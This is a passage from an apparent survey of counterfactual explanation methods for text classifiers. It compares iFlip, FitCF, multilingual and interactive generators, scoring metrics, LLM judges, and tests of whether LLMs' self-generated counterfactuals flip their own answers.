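Wang, Wang and Feldhus tried several kinds of feedback. Confidence feedback gives the label that the explained model chose and its probability. Feature attribution feedback lists at least ten of the words that most influenced the prediction, as ranked by one of four methods (SHAP, LIME, AttnLRP and Gradient × Input). For natural language feedback, the generator critiques its own failed edit and then revises the edit to match. It has only the labels and the two texts, so it has to guess why the edit failed. Combined feedback uses confidence, SHAP and the critique together.

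In one example, the target label was "World" for an article reporting that the mining company Gold Fields had won an appeal in its fight against a takeover. The first edit added the United Nations and "global stability" but kept the appeal and the rival company, and BERT still labelled the article "business". The second edit dropped the rival and described a debate "on the world stage" about mining, and BERT labelled it "World". By then the loop had rewritten so much of the article that it was impossible to tell which change had altered the label.

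### How much the loop helps

The tests used IMDb film reviews, AG News, and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. For SNLI, the generator edited either the premise or the hypothesis. The three competing methods were FIZLE, CGG, and Causal What-Ifs. CGG shows the LLM worked examples and lists the quarter of the words with the highest attribution scores. Causal What-Ifs has the LLM reflect on its edits and revise them over several rounds, without feedback from the model being explained. The table gives the flip rates for BERT with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator.

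| Method | Film reviews | News | Premise edits | Hypothesis edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| CGG | 88.7% | 52.6% | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 63.6% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| iFlip, natural language feedback | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 100% | 97.5% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

These rates count any change of label, although the loop stops only when it reaches the target. SNLI has three labels, so a rewrite can change the label without reaching the target. In one example, the premise described a girl pushing a scooter over grass, and the hypothesis was "The girl is outside". BERT classified the pair as neutral, and the target was contradiction. The generator's fourth rewrite put the girl indoors, and BERT's label changed to entailment, which counts as a flip but misses the target. The rewrite is still quite useful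 as an explanation, because it shows that BERT's handling of "indoors" and "outside" had little to do with their meaning.

Averaged across all generators and tests, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of the competing methods, but its texts were 4.95% less similar to the originals. The drop in similarity was much larger on news. With Llama, the similarity score there (1 means identical in meaning) was 0.71 for FIZLE and 0.46 for iFlip with combined feedback. On film reviews, iFlip's edits were slightly closer to the originals than FIZLE's.

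The advantage also depends on the model being explained. When Wang, Wang and Feldhus explained RoBERTa instead of BERT, FIZLE flipped 75.9% of predictions by editing the premise in a single attempt, compared with 73.0% for the best version of iFlip. FIZLE's edits also stayed closer to the original text. RoBERTa may follow the meaning of a sentence pair more closely than BERT does, which would make an edit that makes sense to a person more likely to change its prediction.

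Larger generators did not always achieve higher flip rates. On SNLI, the smallest generator, OLMo2-7B, had the highest flip rates for BERT, at 66% with premise edits and 83% with hypothesis edits.

### Which parts of iFlip matter

The loop is rarely needed for film reviews. OLMo2-7B averaged 0.13 rewrites per review, so most of its first attempts must have succeeded. FIZLE flipped only 58.5% of the same classifier's predictions with the same generator, though much of the gap between the two methods probably comes from their different opening prompts. On SNLI premises, fewer than 30% of first attempts worked, and OLMo averaged 2.2 rewrites. Later rounds brought smaller gains, and after the fourth the texts drifted from the originals faster. Wang, Wang and Feldhus suggest stopping after three or four rounds when it is important to stay close to the original.

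Stopping at the first success matters a great deal, because without that rule the generator kept revising edits that already worked and often spoiled them. With OLMo and confidence feedback, the flip rate fell from 96% to 68% on film reviews and from 66% to 34% on SNLI premises. In one SNLI example, the target was contradiction and the hypothesis described a man making designs in the dirt outside. The second rewrite of the premise had him cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, which worked. The third added a man making designs outside, and BERT's prediction returned to neutral.

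The content of the feedback made a fairly small difference to iFlip's results. Averaged over the four tests with OLMo, iFlip flipped 74.8% of predictions when the generator was only told to try again, compared with 54.8% for Causal What-Ifs, the best competing method. Confidence feedback raised iFlip's average to 80.9%, and natural language feedback raised it to 78.2%. When the feedback used important words picked by one of four attribution programs, the averages were between 74.8% and 78.9%. Picking the words at random gave a higher average of 80.0%.

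Most of iFlip's benefit seems to come from checking each edit and trying again. FIZLE and CGG got one attempt per text, while iFlip got up to six, so the main comparison somewhat favors iFlip. Wang, Wang and Feldhus think attribution does poorly because LLMs don't stick to the listed words and often rephrase whole sentences. Still, using attribution to point to the most influential words instead of the least influential ones reduced the amount of editing by 11%, though it raised the flip rate by only about 1%.

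Natural language feedback is also slow because every rewrite needs a critique first. With OLMo, the AG News test took 17.9 hours, compared with 7.3 for confidence feedback.

### The user study

Three people rated edits of ten news articles on a scale from 1 to 6. They scored completeness (whether the edit gives enough reason for the new label), overall satisfaction, and feasibility (whether the new scenario is realistic).

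| Method | Completeness | Satisfaction | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.80 |
| FIZLE | 3.27 | 2.93 | 3.40 |
| iFlip, natural language feedback | 5.10 | 5.13 | 4.83 |

The gap is large, even for such a small study. But the ratings don't measure whether people understood BERT any better, and the instructions may have led raters to penalize edits that would help people understand it. One sample edit changed "lower profits this quarter" to "lower profits this sports quarter", and the imagined classifier switched from business to sports. The guidelines recommend a low completeness score because the sentence is still about business. Yet such an edit, like the change from 7/10 to 4/10 in the film review, would expose a weakness in the classifier.

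### FitCF: choosing words and examples

iFlip improves an edit after it fails. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FitCF*, try to give the generator a better prompt in the first place. They start from a weakness in another version of FIZLE, which asks the LLM to name the important words before it edits them. When Llama 3 8B did this for AG News, its list included words that were not in the article in 64.5% of cases.

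Their simpler method, ZeroCF, takes the important words from a BERT classifier instead. An attribution program scores the words, and the prompt gives the LLM the highest-scoring ones. FitCF adds worked examples, which it makes automatically:

1. It converts every text in the dataset into a vector and sorts the texts into clusters by similarity.
2. It picks texts near the centre of each cluster, so that the examples are varied, and has ZeroCF write a counterfactual for each.
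3. It runs BERT on the results and keeps only the pairs in which the label changed.
4. It puts eight or ten of these pairs into the prompt, along with the important words of the new text.

With Qwen2.5-72B on AG News, FIZLE had a flip rate of 21.5%. Depending on the attribution program, ZeroCF's rate was between 17% and 25%, and FitCF's was between 39% and 77%. With Llama 3 8B and SHAP, however, adding the examples lowered the flip rate on AG News from 98% to 94%, although the edits became smaller.

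The number of examples made the biggest difference to how often FitCF flipped predictions. With LIME for attribution and Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, it flipped 45% of predictions on AG News. The rate fell to 18% with half as many examples, 41% without the important words, and 42.5% without using BERT to check the examples.

FitCF's flip rates can't be compared with iFlip's, because the LLM that wrote each edit also judged whether the label had changed. BERT supplied the important words and checked the examples, but the flip rates don't measure how often the final edits changed BERT's prediction. As tested, FitCF is mainly a way to build a better prompt without hand-written examples.

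### Counterfactuals in other languages

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (ACL 2026) tested direct prompting in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. They used XNLI, a multilingual set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and SIB200, a set of sentences on seven topics. Three LLMs generated counterfactuals to explain a multilingual version of BERT. The instructions were always in English.

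To produce a counterfactual in a language such as Swahili, an LLM can edit the Swahili text directly, or it can edit the English version and translate the result. The table shows results for both methods with Llama 3.3 70B on XNLI.

| Language | Flip rate, direct | Flip rate, translated | Similarity, direct | Similarity, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.9% | – | 0.84 | – |
| Spanish | 44.7% | 50.0% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
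| German | 42.3% | 47.6% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 41.3% | 44.7% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Arabic | 36.9% | 45.1% | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Swahili | 34.4% | 44.8% | 0.89 | 0.34 |

Translation raised the flip rate in every language here, but never quite to the English level, and the texts moved further from the originals. This makes the result hard to interpret. A text that goes through English and back will have different wording even if nobody edits its meaning, and the new wording alone could change the classifier's answer. A reader also couldn't separate the deliberate edit from the translator's choices. (The very low similarity for Swahili partly reflects the scoring program, which also rated the unedited Swahili texts as unlike their equivalents in other languages.)

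Flip rates were much higher on SIB200, between 73% and 92% for direct edits, since changing a topic word is easier than changing the logical relation between two sentences. Translation lowered Llama's flip rate on this dataset in four of the five languages. The Arabic figures for SIB200 mean little, because the classifier labelled only 38% of the original Arabic sentences correctly and a model that unreliable may change its answer after almost any edit.

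The LLMs made similar edits in English, German and Spanish. To turn a sentence about the footballer Vidal joining Barcelona into one about travel, they tended to replace "join" with "visit" or "travel" and "season" with "year", while the Arabic version added a mention of Dubai.

### Four recurring errors

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found four kinds of error in every language they studied. To illustrate each with an invented example, suppose the generator has to edit the sentence about the athlete's marathon record so that its topic changes from sports to health.

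Copying, where the model returns the sentence unchanged, was the most prominent problem, affecting 6.7% of edits on SIB200 and 2.1% on XNLI. A program can easily detect a copy and prompt the model again.

LLMs often just added a "not" and left the rest of the text unchanged, especially in English and German, where negation is simple and explicit. Such an edit would produce "The athlete did not set a new record in the marathon", which reverses the meaning but is still about sports.

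A counterfactual becomes inconsistent when the LLM adds something without adjusting the rest of the text, as in "The athlete set a new record in the marathon, which doctors had prevented from taking place". Wang, Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar text, in which an event had both happened and been prohibited. A classifier may well change its label for such texts, so the flip rate won't reveal the problem.

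Language confusion means answering in the wrong language, such as writing the health sentence in English when the prompt asked for Swahili. It mostly affected Arabic and Swahili. Because the model being explained also reads English, such a reply can still count as a successful flip.

Further training can reduce copying and language confusion. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LLMs to prefer their better edits to their worse ones. This raised the flip rate by an average of 12.55% over direct prompting, though each model was tested only on explaining its own predictions.

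### Editing by hand with LLM Analyzer

*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, an interactive tool that lets the user choose what to vary, whereas the methods above give the user a finished edit. The LLM is the model being explained, and grammar rules produce most of the edits.

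The tool analyses the grammar of each sentence and groups words that have to stay together. In "intense pain in the neck", for example, it can drop "intense" on its own, but it must keep or drop "in the neck" as a unit. It generates the combinations of segments that leave a complete sentence, about 46 per sentence on average. A grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of these combinations. Users can merge segments to save time, or supply replacements for them.

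The tool gives each version to the LLM five times, because the answers vary, and records how often they meet a condition the user sets. It shows the results in a table, with an attribution score for each segment. Most versions don't change the answer, so the user has to look for the ones that do.

Cheng and colleagues give the example of an exam question about a pregnant woman with a urinary tract infection. GPT-3.5 had correctly recommended nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic unsuitable near the end of pregnancy. Changing "22 weeks" to "38 weeks" made the model recommend the drug much less often, so the model was using the stage of pregnancy. But it still recommended the drug at 38 weeks in some versions of the question, a risk that its correct answer to the original question had not revealed.

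Eight people tried the tool on a question that required several facts. They rated it 4.62 out of 5 for exploring "what if" questions, but 3.75 for working out why the model gave its answer. Two of them had trouble interpreting the attribution scores. Like the word-swapping methods in the previous section, the tool is less suited to finding cues that are missing from the original text.

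## How generated counterfactuals are scored

The comparisons in the previous section mostly use two measures, the flip rate and a similarity score. Researchers compute both in several ways, and the choice of formula, or of the model that checks the label, can change which generator looks best.

### Flip rate

For N edits, the strict flip rate is:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(cᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

The term after the sum is 1 if the explained model f gives edit cᵢ its target label y′ᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The iFlip tests used a looser version that counts every edit that changes the model's label, f(cᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ), even if the new label is not the target.

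*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a third version, which compares the label predicted for the edit with the true label of the original. Under this version, if a model mislabels the original, an unchanged copy counts as a flip. Llama 3 8B, one of the models the paper uses for checking, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 51% on the original sentence pairs in SNLI, so many unedited pairs would have counted as flips.

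None of these versions shows how many attempts the generator had. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. Filtering can also change the flip rate. Suppose a generator edits 100 texts, a fluency filter discards 40 of the edits, and 54 of the remaining 60 flip the prediction. The flip rate is 90% of the surviving edits but only 54% of all 100 texts.

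### Edit distance and embedding similarity

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a score between 0 and 1:

normalised edit distance = Lev(x, c) / max(|x|, |c|)

Some researchers divide by the length of the original instead, and then a long rewrite can score above 1. They also count either words or characters. In characters, changing "good" to "excellent" costs 9 and changing "good" to "bad" costs 3, although the second change matters far more to a reader. Counting words removes that oddity, but inserting "not" still costs the same as inserting "very". (The direction of the scale needs checking as well. The survey by Wang, Qiu and colleagues gives the name "similarity" to an average distance, so a higher value there means less similar texts.)

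Embedding similarity compares meanings. A program such as SBERT turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Embedding similarity can rate a paraphrase as close to the original, whereas edit distance penalises it heavily. But opposites like "dull" and "gripping" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors may lie close together. The score also doesn't show which words changed.

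The two kinds of score can rank generators in opposite orders. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) used three generators to edit sentences from the US Federal Reserve. RELITC, which fills the easiest gap first, made the smallest edits but changed the sentences' vectors the most. The vectors came from the classifier being explained, so a small edit to an influential word could presumably change them a lot.

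### Perplexity and diversity

Fluency usually means perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is calculated from the probability the language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower perplexity counts as better. Common phrases lower it and rare names raise it, so a bland sentence can score better than an accurate technical one. A text that contradicts itself may also score well.

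The fluency score also depends on the language model used to compute it, often GPT-2. Wang, Qiu and colleagues warn that generators that use GPT-2 to discard clumsy sentences often score higher on fluency than unfiltered ones, so comparing the two kinds directly may be unfair.

Diversity is the average distance between K edits of the same text:

diversity = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ dist(cᵢ, cⱼ), summed over all pairs

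Two common alternatives are Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the edits share, and Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. For the edits "The plot was gripping", "The plot was exciting" and "The plot was thrilling", each pair differs in one word out of four, so the diversity is 0.25, and Distinct-1 is 6/12 = 0.5. Someone investigating a classifier would learn little more from all three edits than from one, since they all replace the same word with praise. Three unrelated sentences would score much higher but would not help explain the classifier's predictions.

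### Two edits scored by hand

The toy classifier from the first section scored "dull" −2.0, "superb" +1.5 and "gripping" +1.2, and labelled "The plot was dull but the acting was superb" negative. Two edits change the label to positive. Edit A repeats the last word, and edit B changes two words.

Suppose a language model gives every word a probability of 1/32, which is 5 bits, except the second "superb" in edit A, which gets 1/32,768, or 15 bits. The ten words of A total 9 × 5 + 15 = 60 bits, an average of 6 per word, so A's perplexity is 2⁶ = 64. The nine words of B average 5 bits, so B's perplexity is 2⁵ = 32.

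| | Edit A: "The plot was dull but the acting was superb superb" | Edit B: "The plot was gripping and the acting was superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's total | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Prediction | Positive | Positive |
| Normalised edit distance | 1/10 = 0.10 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| Perplexity | 64 | 32 |

A is better on edit distance and B on perplexity. To pick a winner, we could combine them into one penalty, where lower is better:

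w · edit distance + (1 − w) · perplexity/100

With w = 0.5, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.27, so B wins. With w = 0.9, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.23, so A wins. The ranking changes at about w = 0.72, but that threshold depends on the arbitrary decision to divide perplexity by 100. Dividing by 1,000 moves it to about w = 0.21.

A person would probably prefer B, which reads like a review and is clearly positive. But only A shows that the classifier wrongly counts repeated praise twice.

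### Checking flips on the explained model

Edit A also shows why the flip has to be checked on the model being explained. Suppose a second classifier has the same word scores but counts each distinct word only once. It would still label A negative, so A would count as a failure in a flip rate computed with this classifier, even though A correctly explains the first one. An edit that flips only the second classifier's label would wrongly count as a success.

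Researchers often use a substitute anyway. The tests of GYC and FitCF described earlier both used one, and other studies have used human labels or a vote among several models. *Truth or Twist?* shows how much the choice of substitute can matter. Qwen2.5-32B edited 45 news articles with FIZLE, the prompting method from the previous section. The measured share of labels that changed was 31% with a fine-tuned BERT as the judge, 60% with Qwen2.5-32B itself, and 71% with Phi4-14B, another LLM.

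### Choosing a judge for the true label

Wang and colleagues were asking a different question, whether the edit had changed the true label. That matters for training data, because a text with the wrong label teaches a model the wrong thing. Ideally people would check, but researchers usually leave it to a model, called the judge. The study compared 15 judges that stood in different relationships to the generator:

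- The judge is the generator itself.
- The judge comes from the same family, as when Qwen2.5-72B judges Qwen2.5-7B.
- The judge is a version of the generator that its makers trained further on the output of a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1.
- The judge is independent of the generator. Some independent judges had training on the dataset in question (BERT and RoBERTa) and some had none (Phi4-14B and Mistral-Large).

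Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes generated the counterfactuals by editing news articles, film-review sentences and SNLI pairs, using FIZLE and a three-step prompting method called FLARE. Ninety native English speakers then labeled 15 edited texts each, and the researchers compared the resulting flip rates with those from the judges.

Independent judges that were not trained on the dataset matched people most closely. They were the closest match 2.17 times as often as they were the worst. The ratio was 0.83 for the DeepSeek-trained judges and 0.54 for the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which were the worst match about twice as often as the closest. Yet BERT and RoBERTa were better than the LLMs at labelling ordinary news articles, with F1 scores of about 95%, against 71% to 85%. Fine-tuned classifiers may have learned shortcuts that work on typical articles but fail on edited ones.

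Even the best judge differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average. The task is hard. For example, one article reported that the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson had ended his team's losing streak, and the edited version changed this to a streak "in the stock market" and said Johnson "struck out 14 deals". The judge noted that Johnson was a baseball player, but then chose "business".

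The human labels are an unreliable standard, however. Annotators judged that every sampled SNLI edit from every generator changed the label. That is hard to believe, particularly as their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. On film reviews, the annotators' flip rates ranged from 42% to 73%, while random answers would give about 50% because there are two labels. Annotator error may therefore explain part of the gap between judges and people.

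Labels that agreed more with people's didn't clearly make better training data. When Wang and colleagues trained a new BERT on 500 texts plus their counterfactuals, labels from the fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa generally helped most with ordinary news and film reviews. They attribute this to the three models' similar design.

Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, found another weakness in LLM judges, which tended to agree with a wrong label when it was given with the text. GPT-4 did this less than the other models they tested. It therefore seems safer to show the judge only the text and the list of possible labels, without saying which label the generator was aiming for, as the prompts in *Truth or Twist?* do.

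### McAleese and Keane's comparison

To compare generators fairly, they must all explain the same model and be scored with the same formulas. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) used BERT as the explained model and took 1,000 texts each from SST-2 and QNLI. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

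McAleese and Keane compared five generators. HotFlip, designed for attacking classifiers, uses gradients to find the word replacements that affect the prediction most, regardless of how the result reads. The second generator was CLOSS without its latent-space optimisation. Both could change up to 30% of the tokens. The third was Polyjuice, and the other two were versions of FIZLE using GPT-4-Turbo. FIZLE naive asks for a counterfactual directly, while FIZLE guided asks for the important words first.

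McAleese and Keane counted any change in BERT's label as a flip. They measured similarity as 1 minus the normalised edit distance, and used the median GPT-2 perplexity because a few strange sentences can distort a mean.

| Generator | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
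| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

McAleese and Keane conclude that substitution methods that use the model's gradients flip labels reliably, while language models write more natural text that often fails to flip the label. The table supports this fully for CLOSS. HotFlip was reliable only on QNLI, and on SST-2 it flipped fewer labels than either version of FIZLE, which had no access to BERT's internals. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to name the important words before writing the counterfactual lowered the flip rate on both datasets.

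Polyjuice's low perplexity is limited evidence of quality because its SST-2 sentences were the least similar to the originals, and a generator that rewrites freely can choose words that GPT-2 predicts easily. On QNLI, Polyjuice often returned only the question, so the researchers had to add the answer back.

McAleese and Keane think the prompted models failed on QNLI because, without gradients, they couldn't identify which words affected BERT's predictions. CLOSS also tests hundreds of candidates on the classifier, while FIZLE writes its edit without feedback from the classifier. iFlip's later results suggest that this feedback accounts for much of the gap, since iFlip more than doubled FIZLE's flip rate on news articles with the same LLM and without gradients. But its edits to those articles were much larger, and it did less well on sentence pairs. Its tests also did not include CLOSS or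 QNLI.

### Ratings from the public and central-bank staff

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem checked the automatic scores against human opinion. They explained a RoBERTa classifier that labelled sentences from Federal Reserve meetings and speeches as hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. They compared Polyjuice and RELITC with PPLM, the GPT-2 steering method that GYC builds on. Each generator made five attempts per sentence, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score for the target label, or a random one if all five failed.

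Members of the public rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Central-bank employees rated a small subset for fluency and plausibility. To be plausible, an edit had to resemble real text of the target class, and its changes had to make sense in the field.

| | PPLM | Polyjuice | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 51% | 34% | 74% |
| Edit distance | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
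| Perplexity | 37 | 91 | 101 |
| Fluency, public | 2.86 | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, bank staff | 2.26 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, bank staff | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.12 |

Perplexity ranked the generators in the opposite order to human fluency ratings. PPLM had the best perplexity but the worst fluency ratings from both the public and bank staff, partly because it stopped at a fixed length and left sentences unfinished. Across individual texts, perplexity had almost no correlation with the public's fluency ratings (−0.06). Edit distance correlated more strongly, at −0.21 for the public and −0.56 for bank staff, so people tended to prefer smaller edits.

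Every generator did badly on plausibility, and no automatic score correlated significantly with it. RELITC had learned the vocabulary of central banking but misused it. For example, it changed "expansion in economic activity is still robust" to a phrase about the "impact of the response", which one expert called too vague to carry a signal. Polyjuice scored slightly higher, perhaps because it used fewer specialist terms. However, the staff rated edits to only about five sentences, so the ranking of the two generators is uncertain.

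Dobiczek and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, with sample sentences from both classes in the prompt. On 25 sentences it flipped 88% of predictions, compared with 80% for RELITC, but its edits were more than twice as large. One edit changed inflation "running at a fairly low rate" to inflation "running at a stable rate", to change the label from dovish to neutral. The text seems better than the other generators' output, but nobody rated it. The researchers doubt that it explains much about the classifier, since GPT-4o had no information about the classifier and may have used its own criteria for a neutral sentence.

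### What makes people satisfied

An overall rating doesn't show what people liked about an explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analyses ratings by 206 people, minus 10 who were excluded for careless or unreliable answers. Each person read 30 scenarios and rated overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The scenarios came from tables of personal data. In one, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

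The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts satisfaction from the other ratings. A one-point rise in either feasibility (whether the person could realistically make the change) or trust (whether the change would bring about the result) raised predicted satisfaction by about 0.36 points on a six-point scale. Completeness added 0.17, and fairness added almost nothing once the formula included the other qualities. The seven ratings explained about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five explained 58%, and completeness became the strongest predictor.

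These figures don't show that making an explanation more feasible would make people more satisfied. The same person gave all the ratings for a scenario, and most of them rose and fell together, so "trust" and "satisfaction" may partly reflect a single general impression. People with medical or machine-learning experience also showed different patterns of ratings.

These results should be applied to text with some care. Feasibility matters to someone who wants a higher salary, but a film critic has no reason to change a review to get a different classification. Instead of relying on trust in this sense, an investigator can run the edited text through the model. Satisfaction is also different from understanding. Domnich and colleagues cite an experiment in which counterfactuals helped people understand a model's decisions without reliably increasing their trust in it, and another in which satisfaction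 and trust rose but people predicted the model no better.

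## Asking a model for its own counterfactuals

In most of the work described so far, a separate generator wrote the edits. But a large language model can classify a text and then write the edit that would change its own answer. Researchers call such an edit a self-generated counterfactual. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that the same weights produce the label and the edit, so the edit could in principle draw on whatever produced the label.

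### The three-stage test

Madsen and colleagues check such edits in three stages:

1. The model classifies a text.
2. The model edits the text as little as possible, so that its own answer would change.
3. The model classifies the edited text in a new conversation.

In one example, Llama 2 70B reads a CV and answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software engineering job. The user asks for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer yes, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. When it gets the edited CV in a separate conversation, it answers yes. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights. It also doesn't require correct answers, because it only checks whether the model's new answer matches the one its edit was meant to produce.

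A pass is stronger evidence than a failure, because a flipped answer shows that the edit works on this model, while a failure may only reflect how the request was worded. Madsen and colleagues still treat failure under any one wording as a serious problem, since an ordinary user will probably ask once and believe the reply. They found that Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were reliable for film reviews but not for their other three datasets.

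### Why the last stage needs a fresh context

If the third stage shares a conversation with the earlier stages, the model can see its first answer and the request to change it. It may then give the target label because the request named it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured this effect by running the third stage with and without the earlier conversation. They tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. The table gives flip rates for the four largest models on three of the datasets: school maths problems, single sentences from film reviews, and yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. In the maths task, the model had to revise the problem so that its answer became a specified number 1 to 10 higher than before.

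| Model | Maths, fresh | Maths, earlier turns visible | Reviews, fresh | Reviews, earlier turns visible | Decisions, fresh | Decisions, earlier turns visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 61% | 94% | 86% | 90% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 84% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% | 98% | 99% | 84% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3% | 54% | 92% | 54% | 84% | 66% |

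In maths, the models were probably repeating the number in the request instead of solving the revised problem. The earlier turns can also lower the flip rate, as they did for DeepSeek-R1 on film reviews, perhaps because the model keeps its first answer. Leaving the conversation in place can therefore make the measured flip rate too high or too low, and nobody can correct for this afterwards.

Letting the model see its first answer while it writes the edit does no such harm. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* compared ways of prompting for the edit, and keeping the first answer visible gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

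### Flip rates depend on the task

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that, with a fresh context, flip rates on film reviews were 84% or more for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate was 42%. When models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, the rates ranged from 0% to 100%. In maths, no model's rate was above 13%.

The maths result may reflect Llama's arithmetic more than its self-knowledge. In one problem, a man fills a box with sweets until it weighs 2 pounds, adds brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of sweets and then doubles the total, which gives 16 pounds. Llama had to edit the problem so that the answer became 25. It changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 when it solved its own problem. To get 25, it needed to solve 2(3w + 2) = 25, which gives w = 3.5, and it could have got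 this algebra wrong even with perfect knowledge of its own habits.

On film reviews, where flip rates were high, the successful edits changed an average of 42% to 80% of the text, depending on the model. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked each model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. For Llama 3.3 70B on the yes-or-no decisions, this reduced the average edit from 30% to 11% of the text but also lowered the flip rate from 90% to 47%. On pairs of sentences, however, the same prompt doubled the size of Llama's edits and slightly raised the flip rate.

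### Flipping the answer without overshooting

An edit that changes 11% of a text may still be far larger than necessary, but with ordinary text nobody can find the smallest edit to compare it with. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using descriptions containing only two to four facts. For house prices, the facts were the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which made 1,600 possible houses. They asked each model about every house, and whether it would cost more than $1.5 million, so they knew exactly where the model's decision boundary was. They did the same for income, predicted from age and education, and for heart disease.

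They measured the distance between the original x and the edit c as the average change across the p facts, each divided by its full range:

d(x, c) = (1/p) Σ |xₖ − cₖ| / rangeₖ

The excess distance is d(x, c) minus the distance to the nearest input that would have flipped the answer. Suppose a model prices a house of 3,000 square feet, with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, below $1.5 million, and the smallest edit that changes this answer is enlarging the house to 4,000 square feet. Floor areas range over 9,500 square feet, so this edit has a distance of (1,000/9,500)/4 ≈ 0.03. If the model instead proposes the largest possible house, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is about 0.62. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 proposed this largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price. The edit nearly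 always changes the answer, but it shows the user only that the model gives very large houses high prices.

Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest change that would work. The prompt explained the distance formula and told the model to land just on the other side of its own decision boundary. These are the results for house prices:

| Model | Flip rate, plain request | Excess distance | Flip rate, smallest change | Excess distance |
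|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |

The small excess distances in the last column overstate how well the models did, because the average covers only the edits that flipped the answer. The models tended to make a tiny change whatever the house, which flipped the answer when the house was already close to the boundary. Across the three datasets, the seven models found the smallest successful edit 15% of the time when asked for it and 3% otherwise.

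The pattern held for Llama under 20 different wordings of each request and three other distance formulas. Some models may have failed partly because they had trouble with the formula. Given four houses, Llama picked the one closest to a fifth only 72% of the time. But o3 got this right every time and still failed to flip its own answer in most cases.

### Larger models and newer models

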